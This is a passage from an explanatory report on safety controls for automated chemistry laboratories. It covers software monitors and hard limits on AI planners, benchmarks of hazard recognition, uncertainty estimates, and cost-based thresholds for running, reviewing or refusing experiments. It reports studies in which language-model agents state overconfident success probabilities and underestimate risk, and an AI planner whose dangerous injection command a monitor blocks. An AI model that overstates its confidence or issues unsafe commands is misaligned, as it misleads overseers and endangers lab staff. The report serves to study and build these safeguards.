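The guarantee depends on a correct process model and working sensors. Suppose the real reaction is five times slower than the model predicts, and the controller calculates X instead of measuring it. If X starts at its limit, the pump keeps adding 1 percent per minute, and after half an hour about 28 percent of the reagent is unreacted. A cooling failure could then take the mixture to about 72 °C, past the solvent's boiling point, while the calculated margin looks unchanged. An accurate sensor would help,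 but if the controller still used the wrong reaction rate, X would settle at about 17 percent instead of 10. The controller's commands must also be able to reduce the danger enough, and stopping a pump does little once all the reagent is in the flask.

Instruments take commands one at a time, so the state can drift between a command and its completion. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a fixed sequence for each operation: record the request, reserve the equipment, simulate the operation, compare the simulation with the limits, run the operation and confirm the result. In one of its examples, an AI planner issues a command to inject a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner replaces it with dropwise addition over 30 minutes.

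*Safe-SDL* proposes a framework and argues for it mainly from existing systems that use some of its parts. It acknowledges that software cannot control every process. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current, can pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For hazards like this, the framework relies on physical limits, such as restricting the total energy available, and on rupture disks that relieve pressure even if the whole control system has failed. A laboratory can apply the same idea cheaply by using a small syringe, since one that holds 5 millilitres cannot deliver 50, whatever the software commands.

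### Turning written rules into checks

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but most of them are sentences in manuals. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate them into a form that a robot controller can check. For example, one rule for hydrochloric acid is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The translation records the type of rule, the two substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. Ordinary software then turns this record into a monitor. If the robot is about to pour one substance into a container that holds the other, the monitor blocks the action. The language model takes no part in decisions during the run.

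The team collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them to produce 812 labelled examples. They fine-tuned a small language model on these examples and tested it on sources left out of the training data. In a simulated laboratory, unsafe events occurred in 39.5 percent of episodes with monitors from the untuned model and in 23.8 percent with LabGuard's monitors. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so the difference shows the value of better translation but is little evidence of whether monitors themselves help.

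A second test, which replayed 100 scripted scenarios, separates the possible causes of failure. Seventy of the scenarios were unsafe and 30 were safe.

| Rules behind the monitors | Unsafe cases caught, of 70 | Safe cases wrongly flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translation | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translation by people | 54 | 4 |

Translation errors account for the 13-case difference between the last two rows. The other 16 unsafe cases needed kinds of monitor that LabGuard does not have, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. For example, LabGuard has no monitor for reactions that give off heat, which is a serious gap for a chemistry laboratory. On unseen sources, the translated condition exactly matched the reference in only 23 percent of cases, so a person should check each translated rule before a laboratory uses it. All the tests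 took place in simulation.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, a system that connects GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools and a robotic synthesis platform. When a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow automatically looks up the molecule's registry number in international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops work immediately if it finds a match. A separate tool checks whether a public database classes the molecule as explosive.

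This kind of stop is simple and does not depend on the language model's judgement, but it cannot catch a newly designed molecule, which has no entry to match. A language model may not catch it either. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 13 models from six providers and found that models which can tell well-known controlled substances from harmless ones may still do poorly on unfamiliar relatives of those substances, possibly because they have memorised the known names.

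### How well models recognise hazards

If models could reliably recognise a dangerous situation, laboratories would need fewer fixed rules. Three benchmarks test whether they can. The 19 models in *LabSafety Bench* (2024), the written test from the previous section, adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Extra training on safety material helped the smaller models substantially, but other strategies helped surprisingly little.

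The other two use pictures. *LABSHIELD* (March 2026) tested 33 models on 164 tasks, using views from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about images and videos of real laboratories. Sixty of the questions concern safety and standard practice.

| Benchmark | Task | Best model | Score out of 100 | Human score |
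|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LABSHIELD* | 1,439 multiple-choice questions | o3 | 78.5 | 92.0 |
| *LABSHIELD* | Finding hazards and planning safely, in open answers | GPT-5.2 | 53.7 | 87.3 |
| *LABSHIELD* | Judging the risk in the more dangerous tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | All 1,000 questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 93.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 60 safety questions | ACE-Brain-0-8B | 76.7 | 95.0 |

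A good multiple-choice score in *LABSHIELD* did not reliably predict performance on the other tasks. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score but underestimated the risk in 45.7 percent of the more dangerous tasks, compared with 5.5 percent for human experts. The models also paid too little attention to transparent glassware.

General ability did not predict safety scores well either. A small model for robots scored highest on Lin and colleagues' safety questions. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.0, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 28.3, slightly below the score expected from random guessing on the image questions. With only 60 questions, each score could be off by 11 to 13 points either way, but the gap to the human score is much larger.

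These benchmarks do not include the newest models, which may do better. They also test only one answer per question, while a laboratory could give a model several attempts, more sensors and its own records. Even so, a model that underestimates a quarter of the dangerous cases can add useful warnings but should not be able to cancel a hard limit.

### What fixed rules miss and what they block

Nobody can list every hazard in advance, so fixed rules will miss some, and a rule written for one experiment can get in the way of another. LabGuard's correctly translated rules missed 16 of 70 unsafe cases and flagged four of 30 safe ones. The Hein Lab has a rule that liquid may go only into a container that already holds a solid. This suits the laboratory's solubility measurements but would stop anyone who wanted to mix two liquids.

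The rules could block more safe proposals than dangerous ones, because most proposals are safe. If ten of 1,000 proposals were dangerous and the rates from the LabGuard replay applied, the rules would stop about eight dangerous proposals and 132 safe ones. Ordinary work would probably trigger fewer false alarms than a stress test, and in LabGuard's live simulation the monitors intervened in less than 0.5 percent of control steps. But false alarms can lead people to abandon a safety measure. When Wattoo and colleagues visited another laboratory at their university, staff said they had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

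A laboratory can reduce both problems by choosing carefully what its hard limits cover. Limits on physical quantities are less likely to have gaps than lists of names. A cap on the pressure or total energy in a vessel applies even to reactions that nobody has listed. An energy cap still requires a credible upper estimate of the energy, and it does not address toxicity.

For tier C work, the laboratory can list the combinations it permits instead of those it forbids. An experiment missing from the permitted list then waits for a person, which delays the work but hurts nobody, whereas a hazard missing from a forbidden list would go ahead. In tier A, where the worst result is a lost sample, a list of forbidden actions is usually enough. Zhang and colleagues similarly keep chemical, pressure and biological hazards out of their monitor's formulas and leave them to separate controls and human approval.

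Rules that only protect the quality of the data, like the one about solids and liquids, don't need to be hard limits. The software can warn about them or hold the step, and a researcher can overrule it. A hard limit should be more difficult to change. If it turns out to be too strict, a person can revise it between runs, based on a new measurement or better equipment. The limits someone approves for a single campaign may be tighter than the laboratory's hard limits but never looser, and the software that proposes experiments should not be able to edit either.

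## Choosing and testing an uncertainty estimate

Many proposals break no hard limit but could still go wrong. A laboratory can have a model estimate the probability of harm for these proposals, but first it has to choose what the model predicts.

The model has to predict the quantity that can cause harm, such as pressure, heat or the amount of a toxic by-product, rather than the yield. Chen and colleagues likewise treat safety as a constraint separate from the objective, so the software optimizes for scientific value while keeping the probability of a safety violation low.

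For a sealed reactor, the relevant quantity is the highest pressure during the run, so the reactor needs a gauge that records throughout. For a toxic gas, it is the peak concentration in the air, so the laboratory needs a sensor for that gas. If nobody has measured the quantity, no statistical method can make up for the missing data, and the laboratory has to rely on the consequence tier and the hard limits.

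Suppose a sealed reactor has a limit of 10 bar, and a model predicts a peak of 6 bar with a standard deviation of 1.5 bar. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of exceeding the limit is:

P = 1 − Φ((10 − 6) / 1.5) ≈ 0.4%

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a standard deviation of 3 bar, the probability of exceeding the limit is 9 percent, more than 20 times as high, although the predicted pressure is the same. How high this probability may go before someone reviews the run depends on the consequences of an error and the effort a review takes. The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of the runs with a predicted risk of 5 percent exceed the limit.

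### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of a new run from its similarity to past ones. A formula called the kernel converts the distance between two sets of conditions into a similarity. The prediction and its variance are:

μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k

Here m is the average the model assumes before it has any data, and y is the list of measured pressures. K contains the similarities between past runs, and k contains the similarities between the new run and each past run. The variance between repeats is σ_n², I is the identity matrix, and k(x, x) is the variance before any measurement.

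The second formula does not include the measured pressures, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the laboratory has measured. An unexpected pressure reading at 70 °C therefore does not change the uncertainty at 75 °C unless someone refits the kernel.

The kernel's length scale determines how far a measurement's influence reaches. Suppose the model has one measurement, at 60 °C, a starting standard deviation of 3 bar and negligible scatter between repeats. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a length scale of 10 °C, the standard deviation is 1.4 bar at 65 °C and nearly 3 bar at 80 °C. With a length scale of 40 °C, it is only 1.4 bar at 80 °C. Fitting the model to data from a region where the pressure changes smoothly tends to produce a long length scale, which then makes the standard deviation too small where a decomposition begins.

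Far from all the data, the prediction returns to m and the standard deviation to its starting value. If m is 4 bar, the model gives every distant condition a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding 10 bar, whether the reactor is at 150 °C or 300 °C. A cautious laboratory can set m above the limit, so that unfamiliar conditions count as dangerous until it has measured them.

An ensemble is a set of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Its uncertainty is the spread of the M predictions around their mean:

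s²(x) = Σ(μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))² / (M − 1)

The spread of predictions across several models can understate the real uncertainty. If five models predict peak pressures of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 bar, the standard deviation is 0.16 bar, and a peak of 10 bar looks practically impossible. But the models share the same data, so they can all be wrong together if no past run reached the temperature at which the mixture decomposes. The spread also leaves out the scatter between repeats, which the laboratory has to add. Robot controllers can also use disagreement between models as a signal to stop an arm.

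Another weakness of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, is that they cannot predict a pressure higher than any in their training data. Each prediction is an average of outcomes in that data, so a forest trained on pressures up to 8 bar cannot predict 12 bar under any conditions. If no past run has exceeded the safety limit, the forest will never predict that a new run will.

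### Distance from past experiments

A simpler check measures how far a proposed run is from anything the laboratory has done. One common score is the average distance to the five nearest past runs, after putting temperature, concentration and the other conditions on a common scale. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how conditions vary together:

D²(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄)

x̄ is the average of the past conditions and S is their covariance matrix. If the laboratory has always used dilute solutions at high temperatures, a hot and concentrated run can be within the past range of both variables and still have a large D.

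Calculating the distance requires no measured outcomes, so a laboratory can do it before the first run of a new campaign. But the distance ignores direction, so a run 20 °C colder than usual gets much the same score as one 20 °C hotter. It also covers only the variables someone has recorded. If nobody records the solvent batch, a new batch containing a trace of metal that speeds up a decomposition adds nothing to the distance.

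### Conformal bounds and the runs they need

Conformal prediction calculates a bound from a model's past errors, and it works with any model. The laboratory sets aside n calibration runs that played no part in training. For each one, it calculates the residual, here the measured peak pressure minus the predicted one. It then ranks the residuals from lowest to highest and picks the one in position:

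k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

α is the error rate the laboratory is willing to accept. The upper bound for a new run is its predicted pressure plus this residual. With 19 calibration runs and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 18. If the 18th residual is 1.3 bar and the prediction is 6 bar, the bound is 7.3 bar.

This works because, if the new run is of the same kind as the 19 calibration runs, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the bound allows. The argument does not require a bell curve or an accurate model, although a poor model will give a high bound.

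There has to be a residual in position k, so k cannot be greater than n. This gives:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An error rate of 1 percent therefore requires at least 99 calibration runs, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. With 98 runs and a 1 percent error rate, k is 99, but there is no 99th score, so the bound is infinite by convention. An infinite bound is never wrong, but, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, it has no practical use. At the pace of OpenAI and Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures in two months, 99,999 runs would take about five and a half months, and none of them could also be used to train the model.

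*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tails of data, to the residuals and extrapolates from the fit. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions. Those assumptions may fail in chemistry, because a runaway reaction has a different cause from an ordinary error of half a bar, and the ordinary errors may contain no information about it.

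The error rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have drawn. With 99 runs and a nominal rate of 1 percent, the true rate has a 37 percent chance of being above 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of being above 3 percent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows on synthetic data that this spread is narrow with 1,000 calibration runs and much wider with small sets, so it proposes a stricter choice of residual. For example, a laboratory that uses the highest of 299 residuals can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no more than 1 percent.

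A bound's average error rate can be correct even when the bound fails for a whole group of dangerous runs. If one run in 100 is a nitration, a bound that fails for every nitration and for nothing else has an error rate of 1 percent. An optimiser also undermines the symmetry argument, because it is designed to choose runs that differ from earlier ones.

### Confidence in language-model agents

When a language-model agent writes a protocol or judges it safe, there may be no surrogate model to provide an uncertainty estimate. The method that takes the least computation is to ask the agent how confident it is, which adds about a line of output.

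Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If eight of ten answers recommend a maximum of 60 °C and two recommend 80 °C, the agreement is 80 percent. Semantic entropy is a related measure, calculated by grouping answers with the same meaning and then computing −Σp·log₂(p), where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero if all the answers agree, and 0.72 bits in this example.

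Grouping is harder for actions than for facts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Adding acid to water sounds almost the same as adding water to acid, but adding water to acid can make the mixture boil and spray acid. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations, and rerunning a whole synthesis to see whether the agent would make the same choices uses more reagents.

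Agreement between samples has a deeper limitation, which the entropy formula makes clear. For a judgement such as "safe" or "unsafe", the total uncertainty is:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I

H is the entropy, E is an average over different versions of the model, and I is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the versions disagree. If one version gives a 90 percent probability of "safe" and another gives 10 percent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits come from disagreement. A laboratory that uses a single model has only one version, so I is zero even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and ten samples from that model can all repeat the same mistake.

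Lin and colleagues also tested stated confidence on real agent runs. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. One task was to answer questions by looking up documents, in at most six steps. The other was a simulated household game with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

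| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap, points | Late gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household game | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household game | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would have been most useful. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps, fewer than the others. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden some of this overconfidence, because the two Qwen models were underconfident at first and the errors partly cancelled.

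The researchers compared stated confidence with a predictor that used only the number of steps so far. In the household game, the step count separated successes from failures better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's confidence scored below chance because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the questions, Gemini's confidence ranked the runs better than the step count did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. For the larger Qwen model, the difference in ranking was too small to be sure of.

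Rescaling Llama's confidence to match past success rates brought the average calibration error below 0.1 percentage points. But the rescaled confidence was almost the same for every run and no longer separated successes from failures. A laboratory therefore has to test both whether its risk estimates are right on average and whether they are higher for dangerous runs.

In the household game, both models were about 85 percent confident in the action that was their first error. They often repaired the damage, but at most a tenth of these runs succeeded, because the repairs used up the remaining steps.

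Multiplying the confidence in each step gives the confidence in a whole protocol only if the steps fail independently. In the household game, multiplying Qwen's actual success rates over 50 steps gave a 13.9 percent chance of completing them without an error, but the true figure was 27.4 percent. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same runs, just as two steps in a laboratory fail together if both use the same mislabelled bottle. The product can also be too high if the conditions that help one step harm the next.

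None of these tests involved a laboratory, and newer models may do better. But laboratory agents also look things up, which could make matters worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search systematically makes agents overconfident because search results are noisy. It proposes further training that rewards calibration as well as accuracy. Until a laboratory has tested an agent on its own tasks, it can treat low stated confidence as a reason to ask a person, but it can't rely on high stated confidence to justify skipping the review.

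### Holding out whole groups

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random fifth of the data, train on the rest and compare the predictions with the measurements. In a laboratory, this makes the model look better than it is, because experiments are run in groups of similar syntheses and a random split puts runs very similar to almost every test run into the training data.

A harder test leaves out a whole group of runs. To find out how well a pressure model extends to nitrations, a laboratory can remove every nitration from its records, fit the model and the bound to the other reactions, and count how often the pressure in the nitrations exceeds the bound. It can repeat this for every other reaction class, each device and, if it has the data, each laboratory. The failure rate in the worst group matters as much as the average. Small groups leave a lot of doubt, though, since twenty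 runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) reports this kind of test on microfluidic devices, which push liquids through very narrow channels to make droplets or tiny fatty particles. A surrogate model predicts the size of the droplets or particles from the flow rates, the fluids and the shape of the channel. Using only six public tables of past results, Zhang held out 107 groups in turn, including 33 defined by chemistry, 30 by device and 29 by laboratory or published source. None was a reaction class, so the study is only a guide to what a synthesis laboratory might find.

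One of the tables has 868 internal rows and 64 external rows from four other publications. Prediction intervals meant to contain 90 percent of the measurements contained 91.03 percent of those in randomly chosen internal rows but only 55.10 percent of those in the external rows. Almost every channel shape in the random test rows also appeared in the training data, which helps explain the difference. When Zhang held out whole channel shapes, the average error rose from 5.3 to 11.7 percent.

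The same table compares methods. Its last two columns cover a change from simple droplets to double ones, which have one droplet inside another. Its conformal intervals are a simpler variant than the one that gave the 55.10 percent figure.

| Nominal 90% intervals | Random rows | New channel shapes | Other publications | Trained on simple, tested on double | Trained on double, tested on simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
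| Conformal, with boosted decision trees | 95.9% | 86.0% | 45.3% | 33.0% | 6.5% |
| Gaussian process | 86.0% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 95.9% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 40.3% | 60.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 0.0% |

The ensemble failed even on random rows, because its intervals included only the disagreement between its members. The Gaussian process did well in one difficult test, but only by giving intervals 49 micrometres wide for droplets with a median size of 35 micrometres. An engineer could do little with such a prediction, but in a safety check, an interval that wide would at least hold the run for review. None of the models had been tuned, so tuned versions might do better.

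Calibrating on whole channel shapes instead of single rows raised coverage of the external data from 52 to 85 percent, but made the intervals more than twice as wide. The earlier arithmetic applies with groups in place of runs, so a 90 percent guarantee for a new group requires at least nine calibration groups. A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99, and few laboratories have data on that many classes of reaction.

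The other repair gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new ones. With this weighting, every interval became infinite for the other publications and for the change of droplet type. In a laboratory, this would send every unfamiliar run to a person, which is safe but does not distinguish between them.

### Familiar conditions, wrong predictions

Zhang also ran two tests in which a program hid the measured sizes until the predictions were final. In one, the training data included no rows for the surfactant Triton X-100. All 87 new rows were within the range of the training data on every recorded variable, so they all passed a simple range check. But the average error was 19.8 percent, compared with 7.9 percent when other surfactants were held out, and the 90 percent intervals contained only 45 percent of the measurements. The surfactant had changed how size depends on the recorded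 conditions, and no check on those conditions alone could have detected that change.

The other test used data from a second laboratory. The average error was 240 percent, and 22 of the 57 predicted diameters were negative. Predicting the logarithm of the diameter, which rules out negative values, would have cut the error to 43 percent, still about two and a half times the same model's error within the first laboratory.

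One distance check kept 26 of the 64 external rows, and 24 of those 26 had errors below 10 micrometres, compared with 38 of the full 64. But the check kept every row from two publications and none from the other two, so it selected the better sources without identifying the better predictions within them. Ranking the rows by channel size worked even better for relative error.

Zhang concludes that no label-free statistic (one calculated without any measured outcome from the new group) could certify individual candidates. A classifier trained to tell new conditions from old ones came closest, passing in 12 of 30 splits by channel shape. However, it needed the whole batch of new candidates in advance, which an optimiser choosing one run at a time does not have.

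Not every new group produced errors far above the expected level. In two other droplet tables, the error was 1.3 and 1.9 times the expected level for an unseen fluid and about 5 times for an unseen device. In a collection of lipid nanoparticle results from dozens of papers, the error for unseen groups was no higher than expected, because the expected error already came from predicting one paper's results from the others'. A laboratory with varied records and a strict test of this kind can therefore be more confident in its estimates than one that has repeated the same few reactions.

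A few measurements from the new group often helped more than any calculation made beforehand. With up to 20 measurements, the model's error returned to within 25 percent of its expected level in 94 percent of the chemistry groups and 90 percent of the laboratory groups, but in only 40 percent of the device groups. The chemistry figure falls to 27 percent under a strict rule that makes no allowance for errors smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements. A laboratory could take such measurements for a new class of reaction by starting with quantities too small to hurt anyone, although peak pressures in a small vessel may not predict those in a large one.

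The study also tested whether early results could show when to stop relying on a model. After two measurements in a new group, the software could keep updating the old model, leave it alone, train a new one or escalate. Escalation meant a full recalibration, not a human review, and the study counted it as equivalent to 0, 5 or 10 measurements. Each decision rule compared a warning sign, such as the size of the first errors, with a threshold learned from other tables.

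When escalation carried no penalty, the best rule was always to escalate, though this advantage disappeared if the instrument's readings drifted by 20 percent. When escalation was penalized, no threshold rule beat always continuing. The rules needed 3.32 measurements on average to reach a target size, and always continuing needed 3.31. Choosing the best action with hindsight would have saved only about half a measurement, so there was little to gain. With harder targets and four initial measurements, it would have saved 1.37 measurements, but the rules still did no better than always continuing.

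These results concern prediction errors in archived data, not accidents. Continuing after a wrong prediction did little harm because it led only to another measurement. If a wrong prediction could burst a reactor, a rule that stops too often could still be the better choice.

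## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

Refusing a good experiment loses its result, and sending it to a person takes up that person's time. Where to set the threshold depends on how these losses compare with the harm from an accident.

### Chow's reject rule

The standard answer comes from pattern recognition. A program that reads handwritten characters can name a character or leave it for a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, derives the best rule for making this choice. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and leaving the character for a person costs λ, which is less than 0.5. The program should answer when:

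max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − λ

The left side is the probability of the most likely answer y, given the image x. If that probability is 0.9, one answer in ten is wrong, so the average loss from answering is 0.1. Answering is better than rejecting if 0.1 is less than λ.

With λ at 0.2, the program needs a probability of at least 80 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability isn't needed, since 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision. A laboratory's model likewise only has to put each run on the correct side of the threshold.

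The rule also covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the general form, in which the program rejects when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. The costs alone set this threshold, so a better model changes which cases fall on each side of it without moving it.

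In a laboratory, the rule also has to account for the possibility that the human reviewer is wrong, and for the software's option to refuse a run without asking anyone.

### Running, reviewing or refusing

Let p be the probability that a proposed run does harm. The choice also depends on five other quantities:

- H, the cost of the harm
- V, the value of a good run
- c, the cost of a review
- m, the share of harmful runs that the reviewer misses
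- f, the share of good runs that the reviewer wrongly rejects

The cost c is mostly the reviewer's time, but *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also counts delay among the costs of an expert, so c can include the time a run spends waiting.

The expected values of the three choices are:

Run: (1 − p)V − pH

Review: (1 − p)(1 − f)V − pmH − c

Refuse: 0

With a review, a good run still goes ahead with probability 1 − f, a harmful one gets past the reviewer with probability m, and the laboratory pays c either way. Reviewing is better than running when:

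p(1 − m)H > c + (1 − p)fV

The left side is the harm that the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the good runs that the reviewer rejects. Solving for p gives the review threshold:

p_review = (c + fV) / ((1 − m)H + fV)

Refusing is better than reviewing when the expected value of a review falls below zero. This gives the refusal threshold:

p_refuse = ((1 − f)V − c) / (mH + (1 − f)V)

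Suppose a review costs $20, a good run is worth $100, and the reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful runs and rejects 10 percent of good ones. The table uses these figures with an illustrative cost of harm for each consequence tier.

| Tier | Cost of harm, H | Review threshold | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lost sample | $150 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| B, damaged equipment | $20,000 | 0.0019 (about 1 in 530) | 0.017 (about 1 in 58) |
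| C, injury, fire or toxic release | $5 million | 0.0000075 (about 1 in 133,000) | 0.00007 (about 1 in 14,000) |

For example, a tier B run with a 1 percent chance of damaging the equipment has an expected value of $99 − $200 = −$101 without a review. With a review, the expected value is $89.10 − $40 − $20 = $29.10, so the run should go to a person.

A review is most useful where running and refusing are equally good, which happens when p = V/(V + H). At that point, a review is worth paying for only if:

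c < (1 − f − m) · HV / (H + V)

As H grows very large, the right side approaches $70 in this example. A review that costs more than $70 wastes money however dangerous the run is, because the laboratory can refuse the run and lose at most $100. Refusing a cheap, dangerous experiment therefore makes more sense than investigating it at length.

If the harm costs less than $40, a $20 review is never worth its cost. The laboratory then needs only one threshold, V/(V + H). It runs the synthesis if the probability of harm is below that threshold and refuses if it is above. Zhang's archived tests were close to this case, since a wrong prediction led only to another measurement. In those tests, threshold rules did no better than always continuing.

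### How doctors set the same two thresholds

Medicine has used a pair of thresholds like this for decades. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without further testing if it is above an upper one, and orders a test in between. If a review costs nothing, the laboratory's formulas are the same as the medical ones, with the test's sensitivity in place of 1 − m and its specificity in place of 1 − f.

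Doctors' intuitive thresholds can be far from the calculated values. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of the probability of tuberculosis above which a doctor should start treatment when no further test is available. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5 percent, while calculations gave 2.7 to 11.9 percent. In another, with 242 participants in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25 percent and the calculated ones were 2.0 to 5.9 percent.

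One possible explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating a healthy patient than about harm they allow by not treating a sick one. Including regret and cost in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent. In a laboratory, running the experiment is the action that could cause harm, so the same feeling might make chemists too cautious instead of too lax.

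A laboratory can avoid some of this by asking its chemists about costs and error rates and calculating the thresholds from their answers. If the chemists then find a threshold absurd, they may have noticed a cost that the formula leaves out. For example, the Karolinska freezer failure belongs in tier A, but $150 would be a ridiculously low estimate of its cost.

### One threshold for the whole laboratory

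The review thresholds for tiers A and C differ by a factor of about 31,000, so no single value can work for both. If a laboratory used the tier B threshold of 0.19 percent for everything, a tier A run with a 1 percent chance of losing a sample would wait for a person, making the run worth about $29 less than if it started immediately. A tier C run with a 0.1 percent chance of a fire would go ahead without review, at an expected cost of $5,000 for a result worth $100.

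One threshold may not be enough, even within a tier. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. It reports better results on classifying remote-sensing images. In a laboratory, if the model is known to estimate the risk of nitrations at a fifth of its true value, dividing the nitration threshold by five would correct for this.

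The software also has to compare each probability with the thresholds for that particular harm. Suppose a run has a 10 percent chance of spoiling a $150 sample and a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a $5 million fire. The expected costs are $15 and $500. The run would pass under the tier A thresholds, which apply to the spoiled sample, but the software should refuse it because the chance of fire is too high under the tier C thresholds.

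For tier C, nobody can check the model at probabilities this low. A conformal bound with an error rate of 0.0000075 needs more than 133,000 calibration runs, and showing directly that accidents are this rare would take about 400,000 accident-free runs. If the model puts the risk of a fire at 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $500 per run instead of $5. A laboratory that made 1,000 such runs would still have a 90 percent chance of seeing no fire.

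Tier C work therefore needs hard limits or mandatory review, whatever probability the model gives. Compared with running everything, reviewing every tier C run costs at most $30 per run in this example: $20 for the review and up to $10 for good runs that the reviewer rejects. That is small compared with a $5 million loss. But review is not enough when the risk is substantial, because the reviewer misses one harmful run in five. At a true risk of 1 in 1,000, a reviewed run still has an expected accident cost of $1,000. Hard limits should remove such runs before they reach a reviewer.

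Lin and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for software agents, in which the system withholds whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk tier. Coarse tiers can limit the worst outcome even when the estimates for individual actions are inaccurate.

Making the experiment smaller is often the most effective change. If using less material reduces the worst credible result from a $5 million injury to $20,000 of damage, the review threshold rises 250-fold, to a level at which the laboratory might be able to test its model.

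### When asking a person helps

The model's uncertainty affects these decisions partly through p. Suppose three equally plausible versions of a model estimate the chance of damaging an instrument. For one proposal, all three give 0.1 percent, which is below the tier B review threshold, so the run can go ahead. For another, two versions give 0.1 percent and the third gives 4 percent. The average is 1.4 percent, so the run goes to a person. A laboratory that used the median would let the second run go ahead without review, because the median is still 0.1 percent.

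However, a person is not always the right remedy for an uncertain model. The formulas above assume that the reviewer is equally good at judging every run. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, drops this assumption and takes account of what the expert knows about each case. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds up the model's losses on the cases it keeps and the expert's losses on the cases it passes on. For a single case x, the best policy is to defer when:

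E[expert's loss | x] + c < E[model's loss | x]

The best case to refer to a human may not be the one where the model's uncertainty is highest. In the following example, both runs are in tier A, with H at $150 and V at $100.

| | Untried reaction, nobody has relevant experience | Familiar reaction, reagent from a supplier the chemist knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate of p | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful runs the chemist misses | 50% | 2% |
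| Good runs the chemist rejects | 45% | 1% |
| Cost of asking | $20 | $5 |
| Value of running | $0 | $75 |
| Value of asking | −$17 | $84 |

For the untried reaction, running and refusing are equally good, so the model's prediction doesn't help choose between them. Asking the chemist would waste $17, because the chemist would do little better than a coin toss. A small test reaction would be more useful. For the familiar reaction, the model's confidence is fairly high, but asking is still worth about $9 more than running because the chemist can spot a bad batch in a minute.

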